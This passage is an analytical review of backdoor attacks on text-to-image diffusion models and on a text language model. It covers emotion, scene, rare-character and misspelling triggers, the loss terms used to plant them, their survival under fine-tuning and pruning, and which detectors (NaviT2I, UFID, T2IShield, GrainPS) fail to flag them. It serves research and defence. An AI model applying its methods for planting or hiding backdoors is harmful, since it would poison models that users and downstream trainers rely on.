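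Every training caption for the dog backdoor mentions a dog, so the average of their embeddings captures "dog" as well as sadness. The trigger may therefore be closer to a combination of "dog" and any sad word than to sadness alone. An attacker who wanted every sad prompt to activate the backdoor, whatever its subject, would need evidence from many subjects, but Wei and colleagues present each case separately.

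### Repairing one word at a time

A user who notices that "doleful" always leads to disturbing pictures might retrain the model with normal pictures for that word. When Wei and colleagues tried this, "doleful" became harmless in their sample pictures, but "sad" and "sorrowful" still produced the target.

Retraining the model on "doleful" and "woeful" also stopped "sorrowful" from triggering the backdoor, although the retraining had not included that word. Other sad words still triggered it, and the backdoors for other emotions in the same model still worked.

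Wei and colleagues conclude that this kind of defence can hardly remove the whole backdoor. Their pictures support this for one or two words, but the repair of "sorrowful" suggests that corrections can spread to related words, as the attack does. A defender could ask a language model for a hundred sad words, as the attacker did, and retrain the image model on all of them. Nobody seems to have tested this, and the repaired model might then draw every sad dog as cheerful.

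If a single internal switch for sadness controlled the backdoor, repairing "doleful" might have weakened "sad" too. It seems more likely that the model learned overlapping connections between individual words and the target. A few sample pictures can't establish this, but they give some reason not to assume that the model learned the emotion as one unit.

They also tried to detect the attack by computing CLIP scores for 240 prompts and their pictures, half of them triggered, and found similar scores for both halves. This makes sense for matched targets, as it did for the bias backdoors. For unmatched targets, however, the average score in the main results drops from about 0.23 on clean prompts to 0.20 on prompts with "sad". This drop is no larger than the normal variation between pictures, so one score can't identify a triggered picture. A defender who already suspected the word "sad" could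 compare averages over many pictures.

### Emotion in the way a request is written

EmoBooth responds to emotion in the prompt, but Wei and colleagues justify the attack by pointing to the emotions of users. A happy person may type "a sad dog" because they need an illustration for a children's book, while a miserable person may ask for "a dog on the grass". Emotions in prompts probably overlap with those of users, but Wei and colleagues give no figures on how often.

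Later work on text-only language models uses the tone of the request instead. In *When Emotion Becomes Trigger*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) had a language model rewrite ordinary instructions in an emotional style without changing the task. For example, a polite request to correct a sentence might become an impatient demand. They describe emotions by valence (how pleasant they are) and arousal (how intense they are), which gives four broad types, such as hostile or detached. After training on data that included a small share of rewritten instructions, the models gave the attacker's chosen response to emotional requests, with a success rate above 98.25% on the four main models.

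Liu and colleagues compare each neutral text with an emotional version and with a control that EmoBooth lacks, a third version with the emotion removed again. In the models' internal representations, the emotional texts form separate groups, while the third versions move back towards the neutral ones, so rewriting alone doesn't explain the difference. They also tested simpler cues in the wording, and none fully accounted for the backdoor.

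These results come from models that produce text, and Liu and colleagues make no claim about models that handle images. CLIP's text encoder learned from captions, which mostly describe pictures and seldom sound impatient, so it may represent a writer's tone less clearly. Researchers could still use the same control for a text-to-image model. For example, they could change "a doleful dog on the grass" to "a dog with its head down on the grass", which keeps much of the scene and drops the emotion word. Chen and colleagues also use several wordings of one meaning, though for whole scenes rather than emotions.

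## A described scene as a trigger, in any wording

In SemBD, an attack that Chen and colleagues presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, the trigger is a scene of a cat chasing a butterfly in a yard. Any sentence that describes this scene should make the model draw the target, for example an astronaut riding a horse on Mars. Like EmoBooth's emotion words, the trigger covers many wordings, but a prompt is supposed to activate the backdoor only if it contains all four elements of the scene: the subject (the cat), the action (chasing), the object (the butterfly) and the setting (the yard).

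### Eleven sentences with one meaning

The attacker starts with eleven descriptions of the scene, such as "In the yard, the cat ran after a butterfly" and "This kitty in the yard went after a butterfly". "Butterfly" is the only content word they all share. Chen and colleagues treat the embeddings of these sentences as samples from a region and expect the embeddings of other descriptions of the scene to fall inside it.

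The region is fairly wide. In CLIP's text encoder, the cosine similarity between any two of the eleven sentences ranges from 0.60 to 0.94. Every pair below 0.71 includes "The yard's cat dashed after the fluttering butterfly". After the value projection in the cross-attention layers, the range is 0.75 to 0.97. Chen and colleagues take this as a sign that the projection moves sentences with the same meaning closer together. But the projection might move all prompts closer together, whatever they mean, and comparing only paraphrases can't rule that out.

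They also give a mathematical reason why the backdoor should work for new wordings. If the embeddings of two prompts $y$ and $y'$ differ by at most $\varepsilon$, then

$$\lVert W_V\,\tau(y) - W_V\,\tau(y') \rVert \le \varepsilon\,\lVert W_V \rVert$$

and the same holds for the keys. The inequality is correct, but it applies to any two prompts with similar embeddings, including a complete description and a partial one. It is therefore just as good a reason to expect false triggers.

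The success rate was low or unstable with only a few sentences and approached 100% as the researchers added more. One sentence isn't enough to define the region, just as training on "a sad dog" didn't cover "a doleful dog".

### Keys and values from another prompt

Training changes only the key and value projections, $W_K$ and $W_V$. Write $c_i$ for the embeddings of the $i$-th description, $c_{ta}$ for those of the target prompt, and $W_K'$ and $W_V'$ for the edited matrices. With weights $\alpha_K$ and $\alpha_V$, the attack term is

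$$L_{\text{attack}} = \sum_i \Big( \alpha_K \lVert W_K' c_i - W_K c_{ta} \rVert^2 + \alpha_V \lVert W_V' c_i - W_V c_{ta} \rVert^2 \Big)$$

If the keys and values both match those of the target prompt, the denoising network receives practically the same guidance as if the user had asked for the astronaut.

The stay-normal term uses fragments of the descriptions, with embeddings $r_j$:

$$L_{\text{normal}} = \sum_j \Big( \alpha_K \lVert W_K' r_j - W_K r_j \rVert^2 + \alpha_V \lVert W_V' r_j - W_V r_j \rVert^2 \Big)$$

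Training minimizes $L_{\text{attack}} + \lambda L_{\text{normal}}$. SemBD closely resembles EvilEdit, but it redirects several sentences, protects longer fragments and finds its solution by gradual training instead of a formula.

As with "beautiful cat", word order limits what such an edit can do. In "The cat in the yard chased a butterfly", only the vectors from "butterfly" onwards can reflect the complete scene. These include the end marker and the extra end markers that Stable Diffusion 1.5 uses to pad short prompts. The edited matrices process each vector separately, so they can distinguish the whole scene from part of it only through these late vectors.

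### Why a partial description looks like the whole

*Birds of a Feather Flock Together* (2026) tested 5,000 pairs of a foreground and a background word and found that in CLIP-type text encoders, the embedding of a phrase is close to the sum of the embeddings of its words. As a rough model, if the four elements of the scene contribute vectors of equal length at right angles, a description with three of the elements has a cosine similarity of $\sqrt{3}/2 \approx 0.87$ to the complete one, and a description with two has about 0.71.

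By this estimate, a description that leaves out the butterfly could be more similar to "The cat in the yard chased a butterfly" than the paraphrase about the yard's cat dashing after the butterfly is, since the paraphrase has a similarity of only 0.67. If so, no similarity threshold could accept the paraphrase and reject the partial description.

Chen and colleagues found that without the stay-normal term, incomplete descriptions activated the backdoor 77.78% of the time on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 80.85% on SDXL. An attacker therefore has to train the model to treat incomplete descriptions normally.

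If embeddings were exact sums, that training would make the backdoor impossible. A matrix maps a sum of vectors to the sum of their projections, so an edit that left "cat", "chase", "butterfly" and "yard" unchanged would also leave the complete scene unchanged. The backdoor must rely on whatever the encoder adds when the elements occur together. (The additive model describes one summary vector per phrase, while Stable Diffusion uses the whole sequence, so it is only a rough guide.)

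The protected fragments are contiguous pieces of the descriptions, ranging from single words to almost complete sentences. Training has to cover the long ones well because they are closest to the full trigger. But in all eleven descriptions the verb comes between the cat and the butterfly, so any contiguous piece that contains both animals also contains the chase. Any protection for "this cat is with the butterfly" therefore has to generalize from training on other fragments.

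### A hundred new wordings

Chen and colleagues tested the trigger on 100 paraphrases written by a language model and not used in training. The success rate on Stable Diffusion 1.5 was 100%. Across six random seeds, it averaged 99.95% on that model and 99.82% on SDXL. In one sample prompt, emoji replaced the words "cat" and "butterfly", and the model still generated the target.

This is better evidence for a trigger based on meaning than Wei and colleagues had for emotions, because the attack had to work on sentences it had not been trained on. The backdoor's success rate also stayed above 90% after further training on captioned cartoon pictures.

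"Any wording" is still too strong a claim. The test paraphrases had CLIP similarities of 0.65 to 0.94, almost the same range as the training sentences had when compared with the first training sentence (0.67 to 0.94). The test therefore shows that descriptions similar to the training sentences trigger the backdoor, but not how different a description can be and still trigger it. Untested, less similar descriptions might include "a tabby leaps at a swallowtail among the roses", the same scene in Spanish, or a long prompt in which the chase is one detail among many.

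A paraphrase that a person finds close to the original may also have a quite different CLIP embedding. In *On the Brittleness of CLIP Text Encoders*, Tran and Rossetto (2025) used several CLIP models to search about a million video frames with 190 queries. Replacing words with synonyms or paraphrasing a query changed the top results a lot. A small shift in the embedding can change search rankings, so this doesn't show that SemBD would fail on such prompts. It does mean that a tester should choose paraphrases by how people would describe the scene, not by how similar their CLIP embeddings are.

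### Prompts with an element missing

With the stay-normal term in place, Chen and colleagues measured how often pictures still showed the target when the prompt left out one element of the scene. Depending on the missing element, this false trigger rate was between 3.0% and 17.8% on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and between 0% and 37.8% on SDXL.

The example prompts suggest some of these tests were easier than their labels imply. The table shows which elements appear in one example of each type.

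| Label | Example | Cat | Chase | Butterfly | Yard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing subject | "In the yard, the small butterfly quickly flies off" | no | no | yes | yes |
| Missing action | "In the yard, this cat is with the butterfly" | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Missing object | "That kitty moved across the yard" | yes | no | no | yes |
| Missing scene | "A cat suddenly chased the small butterfly" | yes | yes | yes | no |

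The examples that leave out the subject or object also leave out the chase, so each is missing two elements. A harder test for the subject would be "something in the yard chased a butterfly". Chen and colleagues include prompts that replace an element, such as "A dog in the yard chased a butterfly", but they count these as a separate type.

The overall false trigger rate of 3.04% on Stable Diffusion 1.5 can't be a simple average of these results, because the average across all eight types of test prompt would be more than 3.3% even if the other four types never activated the backdoor. The overall rates, including the 77.78% without the stay-normal term, probably come from a different set of prompts, so the rates for individual elements are a better guide to the finished trigger's precision.

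None of the eight types swaps the roles, as in "a butterfly in the yard chased a cat", which keeps the same words but changes the meaning. Garg and Shani (2026), in *When VLMs Destroy What They Know*, tested whether CLIP's summary vector distinguishes pairs such as "cat on mat" and "mat on cat". A simple classifier trained on these vectors identified the original order only 57.4% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Even that figure may overstate how well the vector distinguishes such pairs, because the original order usually describes the more plausible scene.

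Their captions described positions rather than actions, and the CLIP model they used for this test was smaller than the one in Stable Diffusion 1.5. They also found that the relation word could be identified almost perfectly from its own vectors, so the sequence that Stable Diffusion receives contains more information than the summary. But if SemBD depends mainly on the end markers, it may well respond to a butterfly chasing a cat. The trigger would then be closer to a set of ideas that occur together than to a scene in which each has its own role.

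### Common words in a rare combination

Every word in "The cat in the yard chased a butterfly" is common, and only their combination is rare, as with the word pairs of Naseh and colleagues. But partial descriptions of the scene are more common than complete ones, so even a low false trigger rate can matter. Suppose that one prompt in a million describes the complete scene and 100 in a million leave out one element. At a false trigger rate of 3.0%, the partial descriptions would activate the backdoor three times for every complete one. At 37.8%, they would do so about 38 times. The prompt frequencies are invented, but they show why counting only complete scenes would underestimate how often users see the target.

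Chen and colleagues also used "A man on the street is holding an umbrella" and "A dog is chasing a ball in the park" as triggers, and these scenes aren't rare. Many people might ask for either, and someone who asks for the man with the umbrella and gets a pizza will notice. Without a count of real prompts, we can only guess that even the scene with the cat and the butterfly is rare.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Invisible Backdoor Attack on Text-to-Image Diffusion Model*, did use real prompts to choose their trigger, a sentence structure that is rare in a large collection of users' prompts. Sentences with this structure produced the target 97.5% of the time, whatever they described. In sample pictures, adding, deleting or reordering words stopped the backdoor from working.

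A children's book illustrator might ask for the cat and the butterfly by chance, but probably not in one plain sentence. SemBD's training descriptions are eight to ten words long, while *Descriptions of women are longer than that of men* (2024) found a median length of 23 words for Stable Diffusion prompts on the chat platform Discord. *Prompt Stealing Attacks Against Text-to-Image Generation Models* (2023) found that on Lexica, a site where people share prompts and pictures, the subject took up an average of 56 characters out of 237. Most of the rest was style and quality terms, about 11 per prompt.

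In the rough model of embeddings as sums, a prompt with four scene elements and 11 style terms, all weighted equally, would have a similarity of about 0.52 to the scene alone, which is lower than any paraphrase in the test. The backdoor might still work, because style terms at the end of a prompt don't change the vectors of the words before them. But they do change the end markers, which must contain much of the information about the complete scene. Adding common style terms to the same 100 paraphrases would be an easy way to test whether the backdoor still works.

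Prompts are more likely to be plain sentences when a program writes them, for example to generate training images from a list of captions. Chen and colleagues worry about this use. A caption about a cat chasing a butterfly could add an image of an astronaut to the training set without anyone typing the trigger or looking at the result.

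## How reliably each kind of trigger fires, and who sets it off

In a comparison by Chen and colleagues, the attack designed for a zero-width space succeeded 53.6% of the time and the one for a Cyrillic "o" succeeded 97.56% of the time. Both characters are extremely rare in English prompts, so rarity can't explain the gap. The success rate also depends on which part of the model the attacker changes, what the target is and how the researchers decide whether it has appeared. How often ordinary users see the target depends much more on how often they type the trigger.

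### Seven attacks measured by one team

The last column of the table gives the success rates that Chen and colleagues measured. The other columns describe each attack's original design, and Chen and colleagues may not have used exactly the triggers and targets listed there.

| Attack | Trigger | Rarity in English prompts | Target | Part changed | Success (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadT2I | Zero-width space | Almost never typed | Patch, object or style | Denoising network | 53.6 |
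| Sentence structure | A grammatical pattern | Rare pattern, ordinary words | Chosen picture | Text encoder | 66.2 |
| Personalization | "[V] car" or "beautiful car" | Placeholder rare, phrase common | One specific object | New token or denoising network | 74.5 |
| VillanDiffusion | Made-up or ordinary words | Varies | One fixed picture | Denoising network | 90.8 |
| Rickrolling | Cyrillic "o" | Almost never typed | Whole picture or attribute | Text encoder | 97.56 |
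| EvilEdit | "beautiful cat" | Common | Another object | Key and value projections | 100 |
| SemBD | A described scene | Rare combination of common words | Another scene | Key and value projections | 100 |

The comparison doesn't include brand or emotion triggers. Vice and colleagues measured a success rate of 87.9% for brands when they retrained Stable Diffusion's text encoder. Wei and colleagues didn't report a success rate for emotion words.

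The two attacks that reached 100% have very different triggers, but both edit the key and value projections so that the trigger's keys and values match those of the target's description. Rickrolling does something similar with embeddings. BadT2I, VillanDiffusion and the DreamBooth version of personalization instead train the denoising network on many noisy pictures. It seems easier to redirect a prompt to something the model can already draw than to teach the network a new response.

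The success rates may also be for targets of unequal difficulty. BadT2I's triggered pictures had an average CLIP score of 24.72 against the target description, slightly higher than Rickrolling's 23.90. If both attacks had the same target, BadT2I, which missed almost half the time, should have scored well below Rickrolling, which nearly always succeeded. Chen and colleagues probably used different targets for different attacks, or counted successes in a way that doesn't closely follow the CLIP score.

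### Why the same attack gets different scores

Several teams have measured the same attacks. In the next table, "Wang, Guo and colleagues" are the group that developed EvilEdit, and all figures are percentages.

| Attack | Original paper | Chen and colleagues | Wang, Guo and colleagues | Guo and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadT2I | 69.4 for objects | 53.6 | 47.5 | 42.6 |
| Personalization | 99.3 | 74.5 | 69.8 | 61.1 |
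| Rickrolling | Similarities instead | 97.56 | 98.4 | 80.4 |
| EvilEdit | 100 | 100 | 100 | 82.0 |

BadT2I succeeded far more often with patches than with the object swaps that gave the 69.4% figure, so a single success rate for it is hard to interpret unless the target is known.

Huang and colleagues reported 99.3% for the personalization attack and Chen and colleagues reported 74.5%, probably because they tested different versions of it. The 99.3% was for Textual Inversion, which would give an LPIPS difference of zero on clean prompts with the same starting noise. Chen and colleagues measured 0.47, so they must have tested a version that changes the network, most likely the less reliable DreamBooth attack.

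The sentence-structure attack scored 97.5% in its own paper but 66.2% in the comparison. The gap could come from a different target, different test sentences or a weaker reproduction. Researchers usually spend more effort on their own attack than on competing ones, so a competing attack's low score is only weak evidence that it is unreliable.

Still, all three comparisons rank the four attacks in the same order. Guo and colleagues used "cat" as the trigger and "zebra" as the target, and their description suggests they did so for all four attacks. If so, differences between triggers can't explain the order in their test, and a good part of it must come from how the attacker changes the model.

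### Experiments that change only the trigger

A fair test of rarity would change only the trigger and keep the target and the method of planting it the same. Vice and colleagues came close to this, and found that common words and rare strings worked about equally well. The part of Stable Diffusion they attacked made a much larger difference. Zhai and colleagues found little difference between invisible and visible rare triggers. VillanDiffusion's success varied widely between triggers, but not in line with their rarity.

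A newer paper, *Awakening the Hydra* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), compares rare words with each other. It plants backdoors that replace one particular object when a rare word appears next to that object's name. For example, a trigger in front of "sunglass" makes the model draw a sandwich. The method searches a list of rare words for one that moves the prompt's embedding towards the target and has little effect on other objects. The paper compares these words with randomly chosen triggers in a model with 50 backdoors.

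| Trigger, with the full training method | Success (%) | Clean accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 92.5 | 45.3 |
| Chosen by the search | 98.8 | 98.3 |

People judged whether prompts with the trigger produced the target and whether clean prompts produced what they described. The choice of trigger made a modest difference to how often the attack succeeded, but a huge difference to the pictures from clean prompts. A random rare word may already have an embedding close to something useful, or may affect many objects at once, so a rare trigger may still harm the rest of the model.

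Wang, Zhang and colleagues also report results for random triggers with ordinary training, but all four figures are identical to their results for Nightshade, a different attack, on another dataset. This may be a copying mistake, so the comparison in the table above is more trustworthy.

Success also varied with the trigger's position, from 98.8% immediately before the object's name to 97.8% immediately after it, 97.2% at the beginning of the prompt and 88.7% at the end. The text encoder's left-to-right processing could explain the weaker result at the end, but not why a trigger immediately after the object's name worked almost as well as one before it.

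### From success rate to activations

Suppose that a share $f$ of all prompts contains the trigger and that the backdoor succeeds with probability $s$. Suppose also that a share $f_p$ contains only part of the trigger, and that such prompts activate the backdoor with probability $r$. The expected number of activations per million prompts is

$$A = 10^6\,(f s + f_p r)$$

The next table leaves out partial triggers. Only the frequency for the pair "doctor" and "reading" is based on a count of real prompts. Naseh and colleagues found each of their word pairs at most eight times in about 7 million Midjourney prompts. The other frequencies are assumptions for illustration. The last column gives the chance of at least one activation in 10,000 prompts.

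| Trigger | Prompts with trigger, per million | Success (%) | Activations per million | Chance in 10,000 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-width space, by accident | 0.1 (assumed) | 97.8 | 0.1 | 0.1% |
| "doctor" and "reading" | At most 1.1 (counted) | 80.8 | At most 0.9 | At most 0.9% |
| A sad dog, in any wording | 20 (assumed) | 50 to 70 | 10 to 14 | 10% to 13% |
| "beautiful cat" | 200 (assumed) | 100 | 200 | 86% |

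The success rate given for the zero-width space is that of BadT2I's landscape patch, which can appear with any prompt. The range for the sad dog covers two values that would fit the similarity scores reported for one of EmoBooth's targets, and is not a measured success rate.

The success rates differ by a factor of two at most, but the frequencies differ by a factor of 2,000. Raising a backdoor's success rate from 53.6% to 100% would less than double the number of activations, while choosing a more common phrase could multiply it by hundreds.

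Partial triggers can matter even more. In the doctor backdoor, "doctor" alone raised the share of pictures showing dark skin from 16.6% to 33.9%. If 1,000 prompts in a million contained "doctor" without "reading", that would add about 173 such pictures. The full pair would add fewer than one beyond those the untouched model draws anyway, so almost everyone affected by this backdoor would have typed only half of its trigger.

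### Who supplies the trigger

The 0.1 activations for the zero-width space counts only accidental ones. If a malicious prompt-improving tool handled 1% of all prompts and added the character to each, a million prompts would produce about 9,780 activations. The attacker could stop at any time by changing the tool. A rare trigger gives the attacker control over when the backdoor activates and whom it affects, but someone who knows the trigger has to get it into the prompt.

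When the trigger is a common phrase, ordinary users type it unknowingly, and the attacker can't control which users do. Dai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Practical, Generalizable and Robust Backdoor Attacks on Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, consider this an advantage. They argue that "table" is a more practical trigger than "Himalayas" because people are more likely to ask for a banana on a table than for one on the Himalayas. Their own triggers include "cat" in "an image of a mouse and a cat" and "hand" in "an image of a banana and a hand". They used ChatGPT to choose words that go naturally with a mouse or a banana, so the choice rests on a guess about what people type rather than on a count.

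Some of the backdoors replace the whole picture with a solid yellow square or a chessboard, so a user who asked for a mouse and a cat would see at once that something had gone wrong.

A defender testing random ordinary prompts would need about $3/p$ of them to have a 95% chance of activating a backdoor at least once, where $p$ is the probability that one prompt activates it. With the assumed frequencies, that is about 15,000 prompts for "beautiful cat" and 31 million for the accidental zero-width space. The defender would also have to recognize the target when it appeared.

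### Spelling mistakes and training pictures

A misspelling shares some features with both rare and common triggers, because it has little use as an ordinary word but people type it by accident. *Unleashing Stealthy Backdoor Pandemic by Infecting a Single Diffusion Model* describes an attack called Eidolon that uses common misspellings, such as "ct" for "cat". The paper cites evidence that people make about 2.5 to 3 spelling mistakes per 100 words.

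Eidolon targets people who use generated pictures to train an image classifier. A prompt with "ct" produces a picture of another animal, such as a dog, with a hidden pattern added. Because the prompt was meant to request a cat, the picture gets the label "cat", and the classifier learns to associate the pattern with that label. The attacker can later add the pattern to other pictures to make the classifier label them as cats.

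The paper varied how many of the prompts for 10,000 training pictures contained the trigger. In the next table, success means the trained classifier gave the attacker's label to pictures with the pattern.

| Prompts with the trigger (%) | Success against the classifier (%) |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50.26 |
| 1 | 83.53 |
| 2 | 94.21 |
| 5 | 99.66 |

A trigger in one in 200 prompts was therefore enough to affect about half of the test pictures with the pattern. These rates don't measure how often the image model itself responds to "ct", so they can't be compared with the other attacks' success rates.

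Accidental misspellings may also be rarer than the experiment assumes. If one prompt in ten asks for a cat and 3% of those misspell the word, only 0.3% of all prompts misspell "cat", and "ct" is one of several possible misspellings. People who need thousands of pictures will often have a program write the prompts, and a program that fills in a template doesn't make typing errors.

The paper also tested correctly spelled words that are common in captions for the target class and rare elsewhere. These triggers had an average success rate of 98.51% across seven classifiers. They are better suited to automatically generated prompts, because a language model writing captions might use such words regularly.

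### Many triggers in one model

People often modify a published model and publish it again, so several attackers could add backdoors to the same model without knowing about each other. A small number of triggers can coexist, as the earlier tests of EvilEdit and Rickrolling showed.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues tested many more backdoors. They simulated eight attackers who modified Stable Diffusion 1.5 one after another using the same method, planting between 50 and 500 backdoors in total, each with its own object and target. The table gives the results in percent, as judged by people.

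| Attack | Success, 50 backdoors | Success, 500 backdoors | Clean accuracy, 50 backdoors | Clean accuracy, 500 backdoors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EvilEdit | 78.3 | 25.8 | 60.1 | 22.4 |
| Rickrolling | 74.2 | 62.7 | 91.3 | 80.8 |
| BAGM | 67.5 | 58.6 | 75.0 | 58.3 |
| VillanDiffusion | 0.0 | 0.0 | 35.8 | 29.7 |
| Hydra | 98.8 | 97.5 | 98.3 | 96.6 |

EvilEdit's decline makes sense because each edit also shifts the projections of other prompts. Over hundreds of edits, these small shifts add up, and later edits disturb the projections set by earlier ones. With 500 backdoors, the model drew the requested subject for fewer than a quarter of clean prompts, so users would notice the damage without typing a trigger.

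Hydra held up much better. It chooses triggers that interfere less and also trains the model on prompts that contain a trigger but should still produce a normal picture. This teaches the model to respond to a trigger only when the prompt also contains the assigned object.

Some other results are hard to interpret. VillanDiffusion failed even with 50 backdoors, although Chen and colleagues measured 90.8% for it. It was designed to draw one fixed picture, so it may be unsuited to replacing many different objects. EvilEdit's figures, including those for image quality, are identical for all three datasets, which suggests the researchers measured it once and repeated the results. On the ImageNet dataset, Hydra's clean accuracy rose from 62.5% with 50 backdoors to 91.6% with 500. More interference should have lowered it, and the paper doesn't explain the increase.

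In another test, different attacks modified the same model in turn. Hydra's success rate was 97.9% when it came last, 93.4% when two other attacks followed it and 89.2% when five followed it. A model that several people have modified may therefore still contain the first person's backdoor.

### Further training and pruning

Fine-tuning a backdoored model on clean pictures often leaves much of the backdoor in place. SemBD survived both full fine-tuning and the training of a small LoRA add-on. Hydra's success rate fell gradually with both methods, but less with LoRA, plausibly because an add-on changes the model less.

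Captions for clean training pictures usually don't contain the trigger, so fine-tuning on them doesn't directly train the model to change its response to triggered prompts. BadT2I's patch, for example, disappeared only when the captions included its trigger.

This suggests that rare triggers may also survive further training better than common ones. A user who fine-tunes a model on food photographs may well include many captions with "coffee", and those pictures could weaken a backdoor that adds Starbucks cups, but the captions would almost never include a zero-width space. This is still a prediction, because none of these experiments gave a rare and a common trigger the same further training.

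Chen and colleagues also tried pruning, which removes a share of the model's parameters. Removing 30% left SemBD's success rate at 97%. At 40% it fell to 63%, and at 50% the backdoor stopped working. But removing 50% also ruined the model for ordinary use, raising FID from 23.83 to 47.53 and lowering the CLIP score on clean prompts from 25.32 to 17.36.

### Newer models

Several of these methods also work on newer models, usually with slightly less success. Human judges rated Hydra's attacks successful 98.8% of the time on Stable Diffusion 1.5, 96.6% on SDXL and 94.7% on Stable Diffusion 3.5. SemBD's success rate averaged 99.94% on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 99.63% on SDXL across five combinations of trigger and target.

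Dai and colleagues extended their attack to FLUX.1, which has 12 billion parameters, compared with 0.86 billion for Stable Diffusion 1.4. They report success rates above 90% across several models with ten poisoned examples. But they calculated each rate from ten pictures, and nine successes out of ten are compatible with a true rate from about 56% to nearly 100%, so a small difference between two models could be due to chance.

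Additional text encoders make some attacks harder. Eidolon got a classifier to label birds as cats 97.37% of the time with Stable Diffusion 2.1 and 91.30% with Stable Diffusion 3 Medium, in a test limited to that pairing. On the newer model, the pattern at first also appeared in pictures that should have been clean. The researchers had to add a loss term to preserve normal behavior, and some pictures still looked grainy.

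That test also left out T5-XXL, the model's largest text encoder, to save computing power. A clean T5-XXL weakened the whole-prompt attack that Chen, Jeong and colleagues tested. Eidolon changes the picture in a different way, so with all three encoders it could do better or worse than that attack did.

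## What detectors see for each kind of trigger

A prompt with a zero-width space looks normal, and if the backdoor only turns the picture into a watercolor, the picture may not look suspicious either. But a program that inspects the model's calculations may detect that one invisible character has an unusually large effect. "Beautiful cat" also looks harmless, and some detection programs miss this trigger, but anyone who looks at the picture will notice the zebra.

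An attacker may therefore want to hide the trigger from people who read the prompt, the target from people who look at the picture, or the backdoor from programs that inspect the model. A program's result can depend on the trigger, the target and how the attacker changed the model. When people generate thousands of training pictures without looking at them, a program may be the only check.

### What each detector measures

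T2IShield compares the cross-attention maps of the words in a prompt. Normally these maps differ, because words like "dog" and "grass" belong to different parts of the picture. If a trigger makes the model ignore the rest of the prompt, the maps become very similar. One version, FTT, reduces the differences between the maps to a single number, and another, CDA, compares their structure in more detail.

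UFID needs only the finished pictures, so it also works on a model that can be used only through a website. It makes small changes to the prompt, generates four pictures and measures how similar they are. If the backdoor makes the model always draw the same thing, the pictures stay alike when they should differ.

Both methods assume that the trigger takes over the whole picture, but some backdoors replace only one object. In *Fine-grained Prompt Screening*, Xu, Zhong and colleagues found that the attention maps were nearly uniform with Rickrolling and VillanDiffusion. The maps looked almost normal with EvilEdit and the personalization attack, because the other words in the prompt still shaped the rest of the scene.

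NaviT2I looks for a single token with an outsized effect. It was introduced by Zhai, Li and colleagues, in *Efficient Input-level Backdoor Defense on Text-to-Image Synthesis via Neuron Activation Variation*. The detector blanks out the tokens of a prompt $y$ one at a time, skipping words like "the", and computes

$$V_k = \frac{\delta(y,\,y_k)}{\lVert \tau(y)-\tau(y_k) \rVert_2}$$

where $y_k$ is the prompt without its $k$-th token and $\delta$ is the change in the denoising network's internal activity. Dividing by the change in the text embedding allows for the fact that a meaningful word should have a larger effect. The detector then compares the largest $V_k$ with the average of the others, after leaving out the top quarter.

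NaviT2I needs only the first denoising step to check a prompt. To test whether early steps matter most, Zhai, Li and colleagues switched between a triggered and a clean prompt partway through generating an image. The image matched whichever prompt came first, even when that prompt guided fewer than half of the 50 steps. NaviT2I took 1.2 seconds to check a prompt, compared with 7.4 for T2IShield and 33 for UFID.

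Xu and colleagues' own detector, GrainPS, checks whether a word displaces the meaning of an object. It pairs every word with every object word in the prompt and compares the keys and values for, say, "beautiful cat" with those for "cat". In a clean model they are very similar. Some harmless pairs differ a lot, such as "motorcycle store" and "store", so GrainPS subtracts the similarity that BERT, a separate language model, finds between the same two phrases:

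$$\text{score} = \text{sim}_{\text{attention}} - \text{sim}_{\text{BERT}}$$

A low score means that the image model separates the phrases more than their ordinary meanings would justify.

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Exposes the Trigger*, disturb the model on purpose. Their detector, SET, multiplies the cross-attention scores $S$ by a factor $\lambda$ before the softmax:

$$R^{\lambda} = \text{softmax}(\lambda S)\,V$$

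A small $\lambda$ spreads the attention more evenly over the tokens, and a large one concentrates it. SET measures how much the output changes at several values of $\lambda$ and flags prompts that respond differently from known clean prompts. The paper proves that the average squared change is close to $\Gamma(\lambda-1)^2$ when $\lambda$ is near 1, and that clean and triggered prompts can be told apart if they have different values of $\Gamma$. Experiments are needed to show whether the values differ, and which group has the larger value varies between attacks.

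*BlackMirror* uses a language model to list the objects in the prompt and a vision-language model to list those in the picture. If a requested object is missing or an unexpected one appears, the detector removes some of the correctly drawn objects from the prompt, generates new pictures and checks whether the mismatch persists. Without this second stage, an average of 93% of clean prompts caused a false alarm, because image models often add things that the prompt doesn't mention.

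The newest of these detectors, NDDL, was published in September 2026. Li, Liu and colleagues trained it on clean prompts to predict how the attention, the latent and the noise estimate change from one denoising step to the next. NDDL flags a prompt if the actual changes differ too much from the prediction. Against BadT2I, each of the three measurements alone gave 59% to 64% accuracy, but together they reached 99%. NDDL worked best in the middle of the denoising process, whereas NaviT2I relies on the very beginning.

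### Detection rates for seven attacks

In the table, Chen and colleagues give the percentage of triggered prompts that each detector flagged. The first row shows false alarms on an untouched model. The trigger descriptions follow each attack's usual design.

| Attack and trigger | NaviT2I | UFID | T2IShield-FTT | T2IShield-CDA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (false alarms) | 9.76 | 18.65 | 11.41 | 5.39 |
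| BadT2I, zero-width space | 96.00 | 46.50 | 13.60 | 7.40 |
| Rickrolling, Cyrillic "o" | 68.60 | 67.50 | 83.67 | 69.85 |
| VillanDiffusion, made-up or ordinary word | 99.00 | 85.76 | 96.70 | 68.51 |
| Personalization, placeholder or phrase | 100 | 28.50 | 36.40 | 27.90 |
| EvilEdit, "beautiful cat" | 22.19 | 37.00 | 35.20 | 10.80 |
| Sentence structure | 82.95 | 25.70 | 4.00 | 0.20 |
| SemBD, described scene | 12.00 | 20.05 | 25.80 | 2.00 |

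NaviT2I flagged SemBD's prompts hardly more often than it flagged clean prompts on an unmodified model, and UFID did no better. T2IShield-FTT flagged SemBD's prompts at more than twice its false alarm rate, so SemBD leaves some trace in the attention maps.

The NaviT2I column seems to show that rare triggers are easier to catch, but both versions of T2IShield flagged the zero-width space less often than "beautiful cat".

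### What a false alarm rate means in practice

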